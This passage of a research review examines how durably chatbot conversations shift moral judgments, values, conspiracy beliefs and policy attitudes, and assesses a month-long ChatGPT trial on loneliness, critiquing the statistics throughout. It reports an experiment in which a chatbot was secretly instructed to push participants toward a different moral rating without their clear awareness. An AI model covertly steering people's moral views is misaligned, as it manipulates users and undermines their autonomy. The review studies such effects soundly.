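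The actual follow-up average was 6.81, a total fall of 0.67 from the first rating. If the correlation of 0.7 is right, regression to the mean accounts for about 0.44 of that fall, and the remaining 0.23 is a lasting effect, a little under half of the initial 0.50. With a correlation of 0.85, regression would explain only a third of the total fall, and with 0.55 it would explain all of it. Settling this would require comparing the change from the first rating to the follow-up in discussed events with the same change in controls that had similar first ratings. Teng and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they give the significance of the fall in the high-rated controls but not its size.

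The chatbot usually argued towards the middle of the scale, so its influence is also hard to separate from the effect of simply thinking about an event for five minutes. People who reflect on why a manager might have promoted a relative may become less certain of a harsh verdict, whoever prompts the reflection. Splitting the controls can't solve this, since control participants spent those five minutes on cats and dogs. If the researchers had randomized the direction in which the chatbot argued for every event, they could have compared upward and downward persuasion from the same starting rating, which would also have dealt with regression to the mean.

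### Did the effect grow?

The claim that the effect strengthened has little support even if regression played no part. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference, in either direction, between ratings right after the conversation and ratings two weeks later. They base the claim on larger values of Cohen's *d* at follow-up, but those values appear to be wrong.

For repeated measurements of the same people, the usual *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which equals the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. For the persuasion index, the immediate comparison has *t* = 3.514 with 51 people, so *d* should be about 0.49, but the paper reports 0.181. At follow-up, *t* = 2.081 with 45 people, so *d* should be about 0.31, but the paper reports 0.413. The published effect size more than doubles by follow-up, while the one calculated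 from the paper's *t* statistics falls.

The most likely explanation is that the paper gives standard deviations of the changes where it should give *d*. In the strictness condition, for example, ratings rose by 1.25 points immediately, with a published *d* of 1.576. A true *d* of that size in 26 people would mean a *t* of about 8 and a *p* value far below the 0.001 that the paper reports. If 1.576 is the standard deviation, *t* is about 4, which fits the reported *p* value once it is corrected for three comparisons. The effect sizes can be recalculated on that reading:

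| | People | Average change | Published *d* | Recalculated *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, right after | 26 | +1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, two weeks later | 26 | +1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient, right after | 47 | −0.50 | 0.826 | 0.61 |
| More lenient, two weeks later | 47 | −0.67 | 1.052 | 0.64 |

The average changes grew slightly, as they would if regression occurred during the two weeks. But most of the apparent strengthening arose because the changes varied more from person to person after two weeks than after five minutes.

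### Punishment and awareness

The results for punishment were weaker. The persuasion index showed a modest effect right after the conversations (*p* = 0.026) and none at the two-week follow-up. When Teng and colleagues analysed the two directions separately, arguments for leniency had no significant effect at either time. Arguments for strictness had a significant effect only at follow-up, when ratings of deserved punishment had risen from 3.23 to 4.25. Regression to the mean could account for some of that rise, because participants tended to assign little punishment to acts they had rated as not very immoral.

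Teng and colleagues rightly point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality ratings, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate response that builds on a moral judgment. Still, someone who had really come to see nepotism as less serious would probably want to punish it less, and on this evidence participants did not.

The evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is weak. They rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets, but people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. The researchers would have learned more by asking participants at the end what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve.

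### A chatbot that recommended nothing

Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary advice. They instructed their chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The 200 American participants read three real dilemmas, one at a time, from people who had asked for advice online. In each, personal goals conflicted with obligations to others. One person had to choose between a better-paid job and the city his partner preferred. Another was an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third had signed a lease two hours away from the family and younger sibling he helped to support.

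After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a third of the PVQ-RR values questionnaire. Three arms of 50 people discussed the second dilemma, but not the others, with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The fourth arm instead read a fixed text, compiled from all three models' output, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

People who had a conversation shifted towards personal focus compared with those who only read. The shift was 0.43 points on the six-point scale with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Most of it came from the self-enhancement values, power and achievement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the uncentred ratings changed little, so people gave more weight to success without reporting much less concern for others.

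Participants handled the third dilemma without AI, in a phase that took only about six minutes. By then, the differences from the control arm were between −0.06 and 0.08, so the retention ratio was close to zero, although the margin of error of roughly 0.26 points for each arm leaves room for a small remaining effect. About a third of the narrowing came from the control arm, whose personal focus also rose by 0.11 points between the second and third dilemmas. Without a control arm, the chatbots' effect would therefore have looked more durable than it was. The cause of the control arm's rise is unclear, but Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that answering values questionnaires repeatedly may draw attention to values.

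At the third dilemma, however, people who had talked to a chatbot varied less than the control arm in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they had not converged on the same priorities. Comparing averages would not reveal this difference. It is hard to interpret because it was clear only after the chatbots were removed and came partly from greater variation in the control arm.

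The experiment doesn't show which part of the conversation mattered. Participants in the chatbot arms spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, so the extra thinking time may have contributed. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models have absorbed Western individualism, citing audits of what such models write. But all three chatbots had the same instructions and opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, which could also have pushed people in a common direction. How much participants liked or trusted their chatbot did not significantly predict how far their priorities moved.

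### When is a changed answer a changed value?

Even a well-controlled experiment shows only that people's answers changed. Besides a change in values, there are at least three other explanations.

One is a demand effect, in which participants try to please the researchers, as Rokeach's students may have done. The risk was high in Lyu and colleagues' study because participants heard the same kind of argument about 20 dilemmas in a row. Teng and colleagues asked participants after every conversation how convincing the chatbot was, a fairly strong hint that the study was about persuasion. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, named no values in the chatbots' instructions, and revealed the real purpose only at the end. A demand effect was still possible, but only if participants guessed that they were supposed to care more about success.

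Lyu and colleagues argue that a two-week delay is enough to distinguish people who have internalised an argument from people who are merely complying, and to reduce the influence of memory. The first point is reasonable, since participants had no chatbot to agree with at follow-up. The second is more doubtful, because talking through a dilemma about smothering a baby is memorable. A participant who sees the dilemma again may recall her earlier conclusion and repeat it to be consistent. She may also remember the chatbot's argument and still find it persuasive. In that case her judgment of the dilemma has really changed, but she might not apply the argument to a new case.

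The third explanation is that people's understanding of the scale has changed. A participant might first rate a teacher hitting someone with a ruler 8 out of 9, then spend five minutes comparing it with worse acts and decide to reserve 8 for those. If she then rated it 6, she would still disapprove of it as much as before. Teng and colleagues' chatbot was instructed to offer a "comparative perspective" and to mention proportionality, which makes this explanation more plausible. But if people had recalibrated the whole scale, their ratings of the control events should also have shifted, and those ratings did not shift during the session.

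Participants' judgments of the control events stayed stable, which also counts against calling the result a change in values. If participants had come to care less about rules or fairness in general, they should have become more lenient about events they had not discussed. This test isn't decisive, because the chatbot often made the same person stricter about one event and more lenient about another. But these opposite shifts are also evidence against a change in values, since no single change would explain both.

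Researchers can use parallel forms of a questionnaire, as Rahman and colleagues did, so that participants can't repeat remembered answers. Testing people on new cases at follow-up shows whether an effect extends beyond the cases they discussed. Lyu and colleagues, for example, could have let people discuss ten of the dilemmas and tested them later on all 20. Asking participants to rate a few events that nobody discusses, including some extremely bad ones, would reveal a change in how they use the scale. Behaviour, which none of the three experiments measured, is the most convincing outcome, especially when it requires a sacrifice, such as giving away part of the payment for the study.

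### Why the experiments disagree about duration

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one effect lasted two weeks and another only minutes.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's approach | Argued for one moral outlook | Secretly argued for a different rating | Helped people think, with no recommendation |
| Amount of discussion | 20 dilemmas | Four events, five minutes each | One dilemma, up to ten minutes |
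| Outcome | Judgments about harm | Judgments of particular acts | Value priorities |
| Later test | Same dilemmas, two weeks later | Same events, two weeks later | New dilemma and new items, minutes later |
| Lasting effect | More than half | Uncertain because of regression | Close to none |

The choice of cases at the later test may matter most. A familiar dilemma strongly reminds participants of the conversation, which could revive an effect that was only temporary salience. Rahman and colleagues' participants had no such reminder because they faced a new problem and answered different questions, so an effect could survive only if it carried over. The two-week effects might well have been much smaller with new dilemmas, or some of the shift in personal focus might well have returned if people had been asked about the job offer again.

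The outcomes also differ in how easily they can change. A person needs only one good argument to revise her verdict on a single act, and she can remember the new verdict along with the case. Value priorities are more general, and a conversation about someone else's job offer gives her little reason to reconsider how much success matters in her own life. The priorities she had in mind during the conversation can therefore fade when she turns to something else. Rahman and colleagues interpret their result this way.

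Lyu and colleagues' chatbots also had more opportunity to teach something, because each applied one principle to 20 different cases. Bardi and Goodwin expect lasting change to require this kind of repetition. The effect also looks larger because the study compared two opposed chatbots, so any shift in one direction adds to any shift in the other when the difference is measured.

Teng and colleagues offer a different explanation, that AI may be more persuasive than people. They cite earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days, and suggest that the effects of a chatbot's tailored arguments last longer. But learning what a group thinks is a much weaker intervention than a five-minute discussion. To show that AI is more persuasive, the study would need a comparison group that discussed the same events with a human for the same length of time.

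## How long do changed beliefs last after a dialogue with AI?

The best-known evidence that a single conversation with an AI can change people's minds for months comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which studied factual beliefs. Americans argued with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth and had not recovered two months later. When other researchers tried to change opinions about public policy, much more of the effect disappeared.

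### Arguing with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory

The first of the two 2024 experiments went as follows:

1. Participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories and then did an unrelated task.
2. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, in their own words, and gave their evidence for it.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, a model made by OpenAI, condensed the description into a short statement.
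4. The participant rated that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who had not named a real conspiracy theory or whose rating was below 50.
5. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo and 40% to discuss a neutral topic with it. In the first group, the chatbot had the participant's explanation and rating, along with instructions to change their mind. The exchange had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.
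6. Everyone rated the same statement again.
7. The researchers contacted participants after ten days and after two months and asked for further ratings.

Right after the conversation, belief had fallen by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else. In the first group, 27% now rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% in the second. In another experiment, which left out the opening questions about 15 theories, the difference was 12.3 points, but the researchers did not contact participants again.

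Some ratings would have fallen anyway through regression to the mean, because everyone in the analysis started in the upper half of the scale. But in the first experiment, belief fell by only about 1% among people who discussed the neutral topic.

The effect sizes, *d* = 1.15 and *d* = 0.79, are much larger than the 0.4 or 0.5 typical of experiments on values. This is partly because the participants were all believers, so their first ratings were similar, and a small standard deviation makes *d* large. In a later experiment by the same team, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the dialogue and 24.6 points after it. The average drop of 10.9 points equals 0.70 standard deviations using the "before" figure, but only 0.44 using the "after" figure.

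Beliefs that mattered more to people were harder to change. Among those who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world, the conversations lowered belief by 5.8 points, with a margin of error almost as large. The conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, but only by about 3 points.

### What remained after two months

Average belief changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month recontact, with a 95% interval from −2.24 to 2.31. If this figure applies to the people who argued with the chatbot, the retention ratio, meaning the share of the initial change that remained after two months, is about 1. The ends of the interval correspond to ratios of roughly 1.13 and 0.86.

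Those figures don't cover people who missed the follow-up, who made up 14% of participants according to Costello and colleagues. When the researchers made the harsh assumption that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect shrank to 12.7 points, a ratio of 0.76. In a later paper, the same team reports that only 78% or 79% of participants completed the first recontact, depending on the arm. The same assumption would then give a ratio closer to 0.7.

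In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about the data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 748 and 1,346 people in the two screened samples. They still report a drop of about 20% in their summary, and that it remained after two months. The point estimates above predate the correction, so they may shift a little.

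Independent replication would be more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The two-month result most needs replication, but the article doesn't mention whether they measured belief again later.

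### Which ingredients mattered

The 2024 experiments did not establish why the conversations worked. People may have found the evidence convincing, trusted a machine that seemed neutral, or liked having a patient listener. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. The first, with 1,290 participants, compared the standard dialogue with seven variations that each changed one feature.

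| Version of the dialogue | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement omitted the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| First rating given before participants set out their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
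| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. The other versions' differences from it could be due to chance, although the experiment was unlikely to detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. It therefore shows that a chatbot can have a large effect without a neutral image or long replies, but these features may help somewhat.

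The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, added a group that talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group, by 14.6 after the standard dialogue and by 11.8 after a single tailored message that participants could not answer. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the standard dialogue's effect.

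These results also make a demand effect, in which participants report what they think the researchers want, less likely. The chatbot that used no facts still told participants that their theory was false, so they could easily guess what the researchers wanted, yet their belief fell much less. Telling participants the AI's purpose in advance should have strengthened any wish to please the researchers, but belief fell, if anything, slightly less in that version.

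Isolating facts as the cause is harder because, when the researchers took away evidence, the chatbot used stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. Some participants may have found this irritating or irrelevant. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell more in conversations with more factual rebuttal, while storytelling and empathy made little difference, but they did not randomly assign how much of each a conversation contained.

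The 2026 paper reports only ratings taken right after the exchange, and relies on the 2024 follow-up for its claim that the effect lasts. Nobody knows whether the 3.8-point drop without facts would have faded faster than the 10.9-point drop with them. The experiments support the view that evidence changes the belief, but it is only a reasonable guess that evidence also makes the change last.

### Opinions about selling kidneys

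Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer, up to 18 weeks. The study measured an attitude: how strongly participants favoured a society where people can legally buy and sell kidneys, on a nine-point scale. People in four groups talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It argued for legalisation by appealing to overall welfare, moral duty, emotion or a story, depending on the group. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. The session took about six minutes. Of the 632 people in the first analysis, 499 answered again after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after 18 weeks.

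A second experiment with 867 people used GPT-4o to argue for either kidney markets or free trade, with messages about what Democrats or Republicans think. It had one follow-up, a week later, which 678 people completed. The effects below are differences between all the chatbot arms combined and the control arm.

| Experiment | Delay | *d* right after | *d* at follow-up | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
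| Kidney markets | 1 week | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Kidney markets | 7 weeks | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Kidney markets | 18 weeks | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Kidney markets or free trade | 1 week | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The thesis reports an effect of *d* = 0.13 at 18 weeks, but its *t* statistic of 1.44, with 267 people in the chatbot arms and 85 in the control arm, corresponds to about 0.18. Either way, the margin of error is about ±0.24, so the effect could have disappeared or almost all of it could have remained. The apparent recovery between weeks 7 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

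The share of the effect that remained is also higher in raw points than in *d*, because the changes varied more from person to person by 18 weeks, which lowers *d*. Support in the chatbot arms was up by about 0.57 points right after the conversations and by 0.32 points after 18 weeks, while the control arm hardly moved at either time, so more than half of the effect remained in raw points.

Sheen draws stronger conclusions than these comparisons allow. In the thesis, Sheen writes that attitudes remained changed at 18 weeks and that only stories still had an effect at seven weeks. Both claims come from comparing each group with its own earlier answers. At seven weeks, the effect was *d* = 0.22 (*p* = 0.045) for stories and *d* = 0.19 (*p* = 0.08) for welfare arguments. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is trivial. At 18 weeks, the effects were 0.24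 for stories and 0.25 for welfare arguments.

The second experiment has the same problem. A week later, support among people who had talked to the chatbot was still higher than at the start, and Sheen concludes that every type of argument persuaded people in the long term. But support had also risen somewhat in the control group, whose members had only written down their own opinions. Compared with that group, the chatbot's remaining effect was small and not statistically significant.

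*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a larger study, also found that conversations with GPT-4o had a lasting effect on British participants' political attitudes. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

### Why a corrected belief might outlast a shifted priority

Suppose a man believes the moon landing was faked because the flag appears to wave in the photographs. A chatbot tells him that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out. If he accepts this, the photographs no longer support his theory, and they still won't in two months. His belief can stay weaker even if he forgets the conversation.

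Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, describes this case:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

In the second 2026 experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard dialogue. If these ratings were one person's probabilities, the odds that the theory is true would fall from about 4.1 to 1.9. By Bayes' rule, the chatbot's evidence would have to be a little over twice as likely if the theory were false as if it were true. The passage of time alone doesn't change the odds under this rule, so the belief should recover only if the person forgets the evidence, comes to distrust it, or meets new evidence for the theory.

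A shift in priorities usually has no new fact to support it. Rahman and colleagues' participants did not learn a fact that made success more important, so nothing kept the shift in place once they turned to the next dilemma. Daily life also restores a person's old priorities, according to Bardi and Goodwin. It is less likely to restore an old belief about the moon landing, because most people can go months without having to think about it.

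Opinions about policy combine beliefs with values. A chatbot may convince a woman that legal kidney sales would save thousands of lives, but she may still find selling organs repugnant, and that feeling will remain as she forgets the details of the argument. This would explain why effects on policy attitudes faded while those on conspiracy beliefs did not.

The comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because the experiments differed in other ways. The conspiracy chatbot responded at length to the evidence each person gave. Sheen's chatbot kept every message under 100 words and, by Sheen's account, mostly appealed to logical consistency instead of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also don't fit well with a simple rule that changes based on evidence last. As Costello and colleagues note, that study found that packing a conversation with facts was the most persuasive strategy for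 political issues, yet more than half of the effect of talking to GPT-4o was gone in a month. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the shift in moral judgments remained after two weeks, even though facts alone can't settle such judgments.

In Sheen's second experiment, people who remembered the conversation more vividly a week later had changed their attitudes slightly more (*r* = 0.12). How accurately they could reproduce one of the arguments was unrelated to how much their attitudes changed (*r* = −0.01). People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. But people who were already interested in the topic may have both remembered the conversation more vividly and been easier to persuade.

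Friends and relatives who share a person's old belief might bring it back after a dialogue. In the second 2026 experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants how many of their friends and relatives shared their theory. Even among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated conversation. But those participants gave their second rating alone at a computer, minutes after reading the evidence. A rating taken after a month of ordinary contact with the same friends and relatives would be a much better test.

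### From one dialogue to months of use

A change in belief that lasts two months is impressive for an eight-minute conversation, but it doesn't measure a change in people's values. The 3-point drop in belief in theories that weren't discussed may reflect a somewhat broader change in outlook. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, newer experiments on theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk suggest that one conversation may make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. That would also be a broader change, but in how people judge claims rather than in what they want out of life.

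The conversations were also unlike ordinary use. The researchers picked people with a belief that the available evidence contradicts, then told the AI to argue against it. Most people who use a chatbot want help with something like an email or a recipe, and no one has told it to change their minds. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American voters to discuss policy issues with AI models. Telling a model to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations without that instruction. Without it, they detected no persuasive effect and could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

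An effect too small to matter in one conversation might still matter if it recurred every day. Suppose that each month of chatbot use pushes a person's priorities by an amount *b* in the same direction, and that a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives to the following month. The total then approaches

*b* + *br* + *br*² + … = *b* / (1 − *r*).

If 40% of the accumulated shift remains from one month to the next, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political attitudes, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the amount the chatbot adds each month. If 90% remains, it levels off at ten times that amount. If nothing fades, the shift keeps growing as long as the person uses the chatbot.

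Single-dialogue experiments give some idea of *r* for particular beliefs and attitudes, but they can't be used to estimate *b* for everyday use or to test whether the push stays the same from month to month. People may get used to a chatbot's way of talking and stop noticing what it emphasises, or they may come to trust it and be influenced more. Its effects on one day may also cancel out its effects on another. Estimating any of this requires an exposure trial that lasts for weeks.

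## What did the 2025 four-week trial of ChatGPT use show?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT for 28 days, and 981 of them completed the trial. Its four outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It did not measure values.

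The trial is still a useful model for research on values because it shows that researchers can get hundreds of people to use a chatbot in an assigned way for weeks. The paper reporting it has two versions, from March and October 2025, with different conclusions based on the same 981 participants. The problems that might explain the difference would affect a trial of values just as much.

### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

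Each participant used ChatGPT in one of three modes: text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. Within each mode, some people could talk about anything, some received a personal topic every day, and some received an impersonal one, which made nine groups in all. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

This factorial design makes good use of a limited number of people. To compare text with the engaging voice, the researchers can pool all three kinds of conversation, which gives about 327 people in each group instead of 109. A simple comparison of final scores then has a margin of error of about ±0.15 standard deviations. Adjusting for scores measured beforehand would reduce that to about ±0.11 for a value with a test-retest correlation of 0.72. The same trial with a values questionnaire could therefore easily have detected a lasting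 effect as large as the 0.37 to 0.51 that Rahman and colleagues found right after a single conversation.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI announced the results together. The Media Lab's announcement, *openai mit research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, describes the trial as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. They wanted to find out how types of use and features such as voice affect people. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also covers ordinary use of the platform.

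Participants used the chatbot very little. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month:

| Mode | Average minutes per day | Total over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 2 hours 52 minutes |

People in the text arms averaged less than the five minutes the researchers had asked for. Many participants probably did roughly what the study required and then stopped, unlike someone who chooses to use a chatbot every evening. The trial lasted much longer than the single-session experiments, but participants' total exposure was only a few times that of one long conversation.

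### The March and October versions

In the March version, Fang and colleagues reported less loneliness and less emotional dependence with voice than with text, after adjusting for how many minutes a day people used the chatbot. These advantages shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot, especially with the neutral voice. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended conversation, but with less dependence.

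The abstract of the October version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, although both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. The main finding is now that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it also tended to be more dependent on it.

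The October version gives OpenAI no reason to encourage people to talk to ChatGPT instead of typing, though the March version might seem to. The abstract doesn't explain why the conclusions changed, but the March analysis had at least two features that could make effects appear where there were none.

One is the number of comparisons. Comparing two voice modes with text, and two kinds of conversation with the open-ended kind, on four outcomes makes 16 comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05 would be

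1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56.

Testing whether each difference also depends on daily minutes of use adds 16 more comparisons and raises the chance of at least one false positive to 0.81. These figures are rough because the comparisons are not independent, but a few significant results among so many would not be surprising.

The other feature is the adjustment for daily minutes, which can create a false effect however large the trial is.

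### Why adjusting for minutes can mislead

People in the voice arms used the chatbot longer than people in the text arms. Adjusting for minutes compares voice and text users who spent the same time on it. But participants chose their own minutes after the researchers had assigned them a mode, and the mode affected that choice, so people who talk for six minutes may differ in other ways from people who type for six minutes.

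Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness at all, but makes everyone's conversations 1.5 minutes longer. Suppose also that lonelier people talk longer with either chatbot. There are three kinds of people, equally common in both arms, and their loneliness scores (on a scale from 8 to 32) stay the same throughout the month:

| Loneliness score | Minutes per day with text | Minutes per day with voice |
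|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Average: 16 | Average: 4.5 | Average: 6 |

Average loneliness is 16 in both arms, which correctly shows that voice has no effect. But among people who use the chatbot for six minutes a day, text users score 20 and voice users score 16. At 4.5 minutes, the scores are 16 and 12. At any given number of minutes, voice users look four points less lonely, because a person has to be lonelier to type for that long than to talk for that long.

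In a simple case like this one,

gap at equal minutes = real gap − (extra loneliness per extra minute × minutes added by voice).

In this example, the real gap is zero and each extra minute is associated with 4/1.5 = 2.67 points more loneliness, so the adjusted gap is 0 − 2.67 × 1.5 = −4. The example is exaggerated, since loneliness never determines use so exactly. If each extra minute were associated with only 0.02 standard deviations more loneliness, the false benefit of voice would be 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny, but the effects in the March version were also small.

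An apparent benefit that shrinks with heavier use can arise in the same way. Suppose voice adds two minutes of daily use for the least lonely people, 1.5 for the middle group and one for the loneliest, but has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Among people who use ChatGPT for five minutes a day, voice users would look 5.3 points less lonely than text users. At six minutes a day, they would look only four points less lonely. A reader could easily conclude that moderate use of voice reduces loneliness and that heavier use reduces it less.

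The March analysis also adjusted for participants' loneliness at the start, which would remove most of the false gap in the example but not differences that arise later. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he may become lonelier and also start talking to the chatbot for longer. His loneliness score from before the trial reflects neither change, so his minutes of use help predict his final loneliness even after the adjustment, and comparing people with equal minutes is misleading again.

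The benefits in the March version could still be real. Voice might comfort people while the extra minutes it encourages harm them. If voice itself lowered loneliness by 0.15 standard deviations, and each of the 1.5 extra minutes raised it by 0.10, the two effects would cancel out. The arms would then have the same average loneliness, and voice users would look less lonely at equal minutes, just as they do when voice has no effect.

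Keeping voice conversations short would make people less lonely if voice comforts them and long conversations harm them, but it would achieve nothing if lonely people simply talk longer. The trial's results can't show which explanation is right, because participants were randomly assigned a mode but not an amount of time to spend talking.

Random assignment does support estimating the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of what people then did. This effect includes any influence voice has through longer use, so it is appropriate for judging what happens when a company gives people a voice mode and lets them decide how much to use it. Strictly, the comparison should include everyone the researchers assigned. The analysis covers only the 981 people who finished, out of 2,539 who enrolled, so even a simple comparison of the groups depends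 on who dropped out.

The trial could also have missed small effects. In the March version, initial loneliness had a coefficient of 0.877 in predicting final loneliness. If that is close to the correlation between the two, the comparison of voice with text had a margin of error of about ±0.07 standard deviations, and a non-significant result would be consistent with an effect of up to roughly 0.15. That is fairly strong evidence against a large difference between voice and text over a month of light use, at least for loneliness, but it provides no evidence about heavier use.

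### Did using the chatbot more make people worse off?

Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavier use may not have caused those outcomes, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. On this question the trial is a panel study, since random assignment to a mode doesn't make heavy and light users comparable.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the March version in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. They argue that lonelier or more vulnerable people probably used the chatbot more, and that this is a more plausible explanation than harm from five minutes of use a day. They also blame the statistical model, which predicted final scores while adjusting for initial scores, and would have preferred to analyse the change in each person's score.

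Ophir and colleagues give the example of a man named Jonny, who starts with the maximum loneliness score of 32, uses the chatbot a lot and ends at 22. He has improved but is still lonelier than most participants. They say the statistical model would link his heavy use to his high final score without accounting for his improvement.

The example doesn't work, because the model compares Jonny with what his initial score predicts, not with the average participant. Suppose the average score was 18 in both surveys. With the coefficient of 0.877, the model expects someone who starts at 32 to finish at

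18 + 0.877 × (32 − 18) = 30.3.

Jonny finishes at 22, more than eight points below that. If heavy users had typically been like him, the model would have shown an association between heavy use and less loneliness.

The underlying worry is sound, however, because a questionnaire measures initial loneliness imperfectly. Suppose that use has no effect, that minutes correlate at 0.2 with loneliness in both surveys, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85. Even after adjusting for the initial score, people whose use was one standard deviation higher would then seem to end up lonelier by

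0.2 × (1 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.03 standard deviations.

Analysing changes in each person's scores would avoid this error, because stable differences between people cancel out. But it would introduce another if people used the chatbot more because they felt unusually lonely at the start. Their scores would tend to return to normal anyway (regression to the mean), and the chatbot would seem to have helped them. Neither analysis can account for events during the month, such as a break-up in the second week.

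The correlation between time spent and dependence or problematic use is also hard to interpret. Someone who finds it hard to stop using a chatbot will probably spend more minutes on it and score higher on a questionnaire about being unable to stop. We would therefore expect the two to be correlated almost by definition, and the correlation doesn't show that longer conversations made the problem worse.

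Ophir and colleagues' argument from low usage also weakens their own preferred reading. They think the trial's main lesson should be that participants were on average less lonely afterwards, which they consider consistent with long-standing clinical ideas about the value of being heard. But if five minutes a day is too little to make people lonelier, it is hard to see why it would make them less lonely. The fall in loneliness also comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. They are more convincing when they warn that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, since a four-week trial of light use could easily miss a slow effect or one limited to people in distress.

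They mainly recommend assigning the amount of use at random, which would settle much of this dispute. Random assignment would also matter in studies of values, because heavy users' priorities may already be changing for other reasons, as may have happened with Krishnan's MBA students.

### No group without AI

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is worse than not using it. If all nine versions had made people equally lonely, the arms would not have differed. The October result could therefore mean that ChatGPT had no effect or that it had the same effect in every mode.

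The March version reports that participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a no-AI control group, they can't rule out other causes such as holidays and seasons. Such causes affect every group alike, so they don't bias the comparison of voice with text, but they could explain a change in the average across all participants. Taking part in a study could also explain it, because people may see themselves differently after answering questions about their loneliness.

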